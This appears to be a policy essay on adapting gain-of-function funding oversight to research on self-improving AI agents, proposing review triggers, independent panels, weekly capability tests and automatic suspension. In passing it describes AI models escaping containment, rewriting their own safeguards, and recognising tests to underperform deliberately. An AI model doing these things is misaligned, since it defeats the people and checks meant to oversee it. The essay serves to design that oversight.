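Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, describes the July escape of OpenAI's models as AI's version of a "lab leak" in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He says that developers, like virologists, are pushing ahead without clear restraint, but he rejects a ban like the one on pathogen funding. He wants mandatory incident reporting, federal attention to systems that companies use only internally, and eventually a way to limit the speed of development. None of these measures works through grants, so even someone who finds the comparison convincing may prefer a remedy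 other than funder review.

Others have suggested a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research as practice for banning dangerous AI. The forum post *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* discusses this idea but recalls that leading biosecurity specialists seemed to think there were easier ways to make progress. The US funding ban of 2026 is a much smaller experiment, and so far it mainly shows that a government can announce a ban well before anyone is ready to decide what it covers.

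### How AI research differs from work with viruses

#### Copying and speed

Viruses multiply, but a laboratory has to keep them in living cells or freezers and ship them in packages, so an inspector can count the samples and order their destruction. But a team can copy an agent's code or a model's weights with almost no effort, so no funder can recall a self-improving agent once a team has published it. A review therefore has to deal with publication before the team releases anything.

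AI agents are easy to copy, which also helps a funder. NIH could not repeat the disputed Wuhan experiment and never obtained the notebooks, but an outside checker could run an exact copy of an AI agent on another computer to see whether the reported result holds up. The checker would need enough computing power and would have to save the model, because a company may change or withdraw a commercial one.

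Many AI experiments take hours, while an experiment with infected animals can take weeks or months. A six-hour experiment could run 1,460 times between two annual reports. The 24-hour reporting rule in the 2026 pathogen policy depends on a researcher seeing the dangerous result, and an automated project may have nobody watching. An AI funder would need software that detects such a result and stops the work automatically. Because AI experiments can be so short, reviewers could also ask for a small trial and have the results within days.

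#### Predicting the result

Virologists complained that they could not predict their results, and AI researchers have even less basis for predicting theirs. They may replace the underlying model halfway through a project, or combine several modest changes that work much better together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) predicts that self-improvement will come from gains that build on one another across models, tools and the software that coordinates agents. The institute says there is no agreement on which signs should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, and it has an initial grant of $875,000 to work on such questions.

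In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. If so, it makes little sense to ask five reviewers to forecast those outcomes from a 15-page proposal. The reviewers would do better to decide what the team must measure during the project and what result should stop it.

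Conitzer also analyses whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party is making the same choice. Public funders face a similar problem, because companies will probably develop similar agents even if a funder refuses to pay for them. An AI version of P3CO's "credible source of a future pandemic" test would therefore exclude very few projects. It could also favour risky ones, since an applicant can nearly always say that a company is about to do the same thing.

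#### Containment

*Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a CDC and NIH manual, describes four biosafety levels that match the hazards of the work with particular practices, equipment and buildings. GAO reports that biosafety committees at HHS agencies check whether the researcher has identified the containment level a pathogen requires, and compare the laboratory's facilities, practices and training with the guidance. AI reviewers have no comparable standard for a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment for testing an agent.

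A standard for self-improving agents would have to specify which networks and passwords an agent can reach, which files it can change, and who can shut it down. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a system able to modify itself can rewrite any safeguard within its reach, so the safeguard has to be outside everything the system can write to. The paper concludes that human and institutional oversight is currently the only such safeguard. That seems too narrow, since a separate machine that cuts off the power would also be out of the agent's reach. But people would still have to set up that machine and keep the agent away from it.

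Biosafety levels give review committees a common set of questions, so that two committees at least examine the same things. A written standard does not guarantee safety, however. In 2014, CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory because they wrongly believed they had inactivated them. GAO found that NIH refers grantees to biosafety standards but does not monitor whether they comply. AI reviewers could still start with a short list of their own questions while engineers work out something better.

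#### Safety research

Researchers need a self-modifying agent to test whether a monitoring tool can catch one. That agent is equally capable whatever the study's purpose, so a blanket exemption for this research, like the one for vaccine development, would be a mistake. A funder could instead encourage teams to use the weakest model that shows the problem. Researchers can study many oversight failures in small models that could do little damage if they escaped, and those studies could go through a much shorter review.

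### The features compared

| Feature | What the pathogen record showed | What differs for AI | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated", and lists missed new viruses | Gains are hard to predict, and methods change quickly | With changes |
| Who refers | A committee inside NIAID chose the proposals that HHS reviewed | Applicants can present the same agents as tools for another field | With changes |
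| Independence of reviewers | The HHS group was outside NIAID, but the first screeners were not | Many experts have ties to AI companies | With changes |
| Binding force | Sources disagree about whether HHS's advice was binding | Nothing important, since a funder can still refuse the money | As it is, if the rule is clear |
| Award conditions | NIAID kept changing its growth limit and relied on EcoHealth to report | An outsider can run the same software | With changes |
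| Monitoring | Grantees wrote yearly reports, and one was almost two years late | Agents can run hundreds of experiments between reports | Not at all |
| Publication of outcomes | HHS said little, but the 2026 policy requires a yearly public report | Anyone can copy a published method | As it is for decisions |
| Penalties | HHS debarred EcoHealth for five years, but acted slowly | Honest surprises are likely, and big developers do not need grants | With changes |
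| Reach beyond the funder | The rules covered some privately funded work, but only at institutions with federal money | Companies do most of the leading research | To universities, but not to companies without grants |

#### Choosing projects for review

A trigger that combines a method with its likely effect should apply to the whole research process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can happen across a group of agents, people, automated tests and computers without any one AI rewriting itself, as long as the gains from one cycle help to produce the next. A system can also change one of its parts without getting better at research.

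The paper also says that anyone describing such a system should specify how much humans are involved, and where. A funder could ask applicants to state on the application form whether a person or an AI system decides at each step, from proposing a change to testing and accepting it. If AI systems decide at every step and the changes carry over into the next round, the project would go to review, without anyone having to predict how well it would work.

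In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that participants were sceptical about "red lines" for it. One thought that the more concrete a line became, the less it related to the danger people were worried about.

A badly drawn line is a serious problem for a ban because it stops harmless work. It matters less for a trigger that only leads to a quick review, because reviewers can correct a mistake in a few weeks. The funder would also need to revise the trigger often. The White House science office has to update the 2026 pathogen policy at least every four years, which would be far too slow for AI.

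Applicants will sometimes answer the form wrongly. Each year, an AI funder could audit 25% of the statements that a project needs no review, the most that the ITPRB may check. If the audits were random and always found the problem, a university with one undeclared project would have a 25% chance of being caught in a year, and a university with four would have about a 68% chance of having at least one discovered. Auditors could also inspect an AI project's code instead of relying on the applicant's description.

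#### Finding independent reviewers

Moving the decision outside the funding office is easier than finding suitable people to make it. Judging whether an agent could escape a sandbox takes specialist skill, and many people who have it work for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for free access to models. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule covers a reviewer's links to the applicant but would miss links to the company that supplies the applicant's model.

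Specialists should not decide alone, either. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that governing that research was never a technical problem for specialists to solve among themselves. Virologists could estimate how a virus might behave, but their expertise did not entitle them to decide how much risk the public should accept. An AI panel would need outsiders for the same reason. A single panel for all agencies, like the ITPRB, would make sense because there are too few independent experts for DARPA, NSF and the Energy Department to each have their own panel.

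#### Binding decisions and award conditions

A funder can refuse to pay for AI research just as it can for pathogen research. An AI rule would only have to state more clearly than P3CO who makes the final decision. For example, an agency head could keep the final decision but have to publish the reasons for overruling the panel. The U.S. Government policy of 2026 also reaches awards that are not grants, because agencies are to write its terms into contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions as well. An AI rule with the same scope would cover MATHBAC.

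The funder can also require approval for a particular step during a project. GAO notes that NIH-funded scientists already need the NIH director's permission before deliberately transferring drug resistance to bacteria. In an AI project, the equivalent step might be letting an agent change its own training code for the first time. The team could do the preparatory work without delay, and the panel would have early results to consider when it decided.

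A limit on performance also needs a good test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects human oversight, and says companies, governments and third parties could help develop them. These measures are unlikely to be exact. Charles Foster of METR, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, called one benchmark "an early warning sign" because its tasks were far simpler than real AI research. A project that passes a limit should therefore be paused for a closer look, without presuming that the team has done something wrong.

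A limit also gives teams that normally want high scores a reason to want low ones, because a high score could trigger a pause. A team could schedule the test for a week when its agents are likely to do badly, or give them less time. An outside checker should therefore keep the test questions secret and decide when to use them.

#### Monitoring

Yearly reports by the grantee would be almost useless for fast automated research. A checker could receive the agents' logs directly, but the agents might produce far more text than anyone can read. Another AI system could summarise the logs, although the checker would then have to trust that system too.

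*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* raises a related concern, that human oversight becomes empty once people's understanding of the work falls below some critical level. A researcher might then approve every change the agents propose without knowing what it does. The checker could test for this by asking the researchers to explain several recent changes chosen at random. This would take an afternoon and be hard to fake.

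Under the 2026 pathogen policy, scientists must tell the funder if the research aims or key staff change. This rule is worth keeping for AI research, and it should also cover a switch to a stronger model, which may alter the risk more than a change in key staff would.

#### Publication, penalties and reach

The yearly public report that the ITPRB must produce would transfer well to AI research. A funder could publish the number of proposals reviewed, the decisions and the main conditions without revealing a team's methods, and other applicants would learn what the panel expects. The panel might still ask a team to delay releasing its code until the checker has tested the final version.

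The threat of exclusion from federal funding would deter universities that depend on grants. But punishing honest mistakes as severely as concealment, as the 2026 policy allows, would be unwise in a field where nobody can predict capability gains well. Researchers would report more if the funder promised not to punish surprises they disclosed promptly and reserved severe penalties for hiding results or tampering with the stop mechanism.

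The 2026 policy covers all of an institution's life sciences research. A similar rule for AI would stop a university from shifting the funding of its self-improving agents to a private donor's account to escape notice. The policy also counts money for building high-containment laboratories as research funding, and the natural equivalent for AI is money for computing clusters.

This still would not apply to a company that takes no public money. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that rules applying only at public release also miss automated research inside companies.

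### An invented example

In this invented example, a university asks a federal agency for $3 million over three years to build agents that rewrite their own training code. The team will start with an open model of 30 billion parameters. In each six-hour round, the agents edit the code, train a new version of themselves and test it on a set of AI research tasks. They keep the new version if it scores higher. The first version solves 30% of the tasks, and the team expects to reach about 35%. The team wants the agents to have internet access so that they can download software, and it plans to publish everything.

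#### Under a P3CO-style review

Suppose a merit panel likes a proposal, and a programme officer must then decide whether the project is "reasonably anticipated" to create an AI system that substantially improves its own successors. The applicants predict a gain of five percentage points, which does not sound substantial. When the officer asks, they reply that a large gain is highly unlikely but promise to report one. The officer adds this promise to the award and does not refer the proposal for further review, much as NIAID did with EcoHealth's grant.

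A more cautious officer might refer the proposal to a departmental group, which would apply versions of the eight P3CO criteria. The proposal would easily meet most of them. The science is sound, others could plausibly build similar agents, and cheaper training would be a benefit. The group would probably judge the university's ability to work safely by its past record, as HHS did, but the university has never run a project like this.

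The question about safer alternatives would be the most useful. The group might ask why the agents need the internet when the team could download the software for them, and why a person can't approve each change. It would probably recommend funding the project on the condition that the agents have no internet access and the team reports any unexpected gains. The public would see a brief description of the project and the outcome.

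Suppose that in the fifth month the agents find a combination of changes that raises their score to 50%. The researchers suspect a fault in their test and decide to investigate. They mention the result in their annual report seven months later, after about 850 more rounds.

#### Under a revised review

The application form shows that AI systems propose, test and accept every change, so the proposal automatically goes to an outside panel. The panel includes two machine-learning researchers with no ties to the model's developer, a computer security engineer, a specialist in industrial accidents and a member of the public. It has 30 days to review the proposal.

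The panel approves the project on several conditions. The agents will work on computers with no internet connection, and they will not be able to change the tests, the logs or the software that stops them. An outside laboratory will measure their performance every week on 200 tasks that neither the team nor the agents have seen. If the agents solve 45% or more, the computing centre will suspend the project automatically. The team must then explain the result within 24 hours, and the panel has two weeks to decide whether the work can continue.

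Because scores vary by chance, the panel has to choose between a low limit that sometimes interrupts harmless work and a high one that allows a fairly large gain. If the tasks are equally difficult each week and the agents' true success rate stays at 30%, the agents would still solve 35% or more of the tasks in about 7% of the tests. A limit of 35% would cause about 11 false alarms in three years of weekly testing. At 45%, a false alarm would be extremely unlikely, but the agents could improve by ten points without anyone having to stop work.

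In the fifth month, the laboratory measures the jump to 50% at its next weekly test, after no more than 28 further rounds. The computing centre suspends the project. The laboratory runs a saved copy of the agents on new tasks and finds that the gain is real. The panel lets the team continue with a higher limit, but asks it to hold back the new training code until someone has tried it on a stronger model. The panel publishes the original decision and limit, and reports that the agents exceeded that limit.

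#### Where the decisions differ

The funder would probably approve the project at the start under either review. The reviews differ in whether anyone outside the funding office has to see the proposal, and in what happens when the agents improve faster than expected. The P3CO-style review lets the work continue while the researchers interpret their own result, whereas the revised review requires them to stop while someone else checks it.

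The revised review could also approve more projects. A departmental group that has only one chance to decide might refuse a project because it cannot rule out a large gain. An outside panel that can stop the work within a week has less reason to refuse. But the weekly tests would cost $150,000 if they took 5% of the award, and a funder might not think them worthwhile for a small grant.

#### What the revised review would miss

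The limit applies only to the abilities that the tests measure. The agents might become much better at finding security flaws while their score on AI research tasks hardly changed. A capable agent might also recognise the tests and do badly on purpose, although the laboratory could make this harder by disguising the tests as ordinary work.

Weekly tests would not stop an agent from escaping between tests. Only isolating the computers could do that, and the panel would have to use its own judgement about whether the isolation was adequate, because no accepted standard exists. The panel would also review projects one at a time, so ten teams could each stay below the limit and publish a modest improvement, and someone could then combine all ten.

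The most likely failure is that the panel eventually lets the team publish, and a company then runs the code on a model far stronger than any the laboratory could test. The company might gain much more from the code than the university did, and it would not have to tell the funder.
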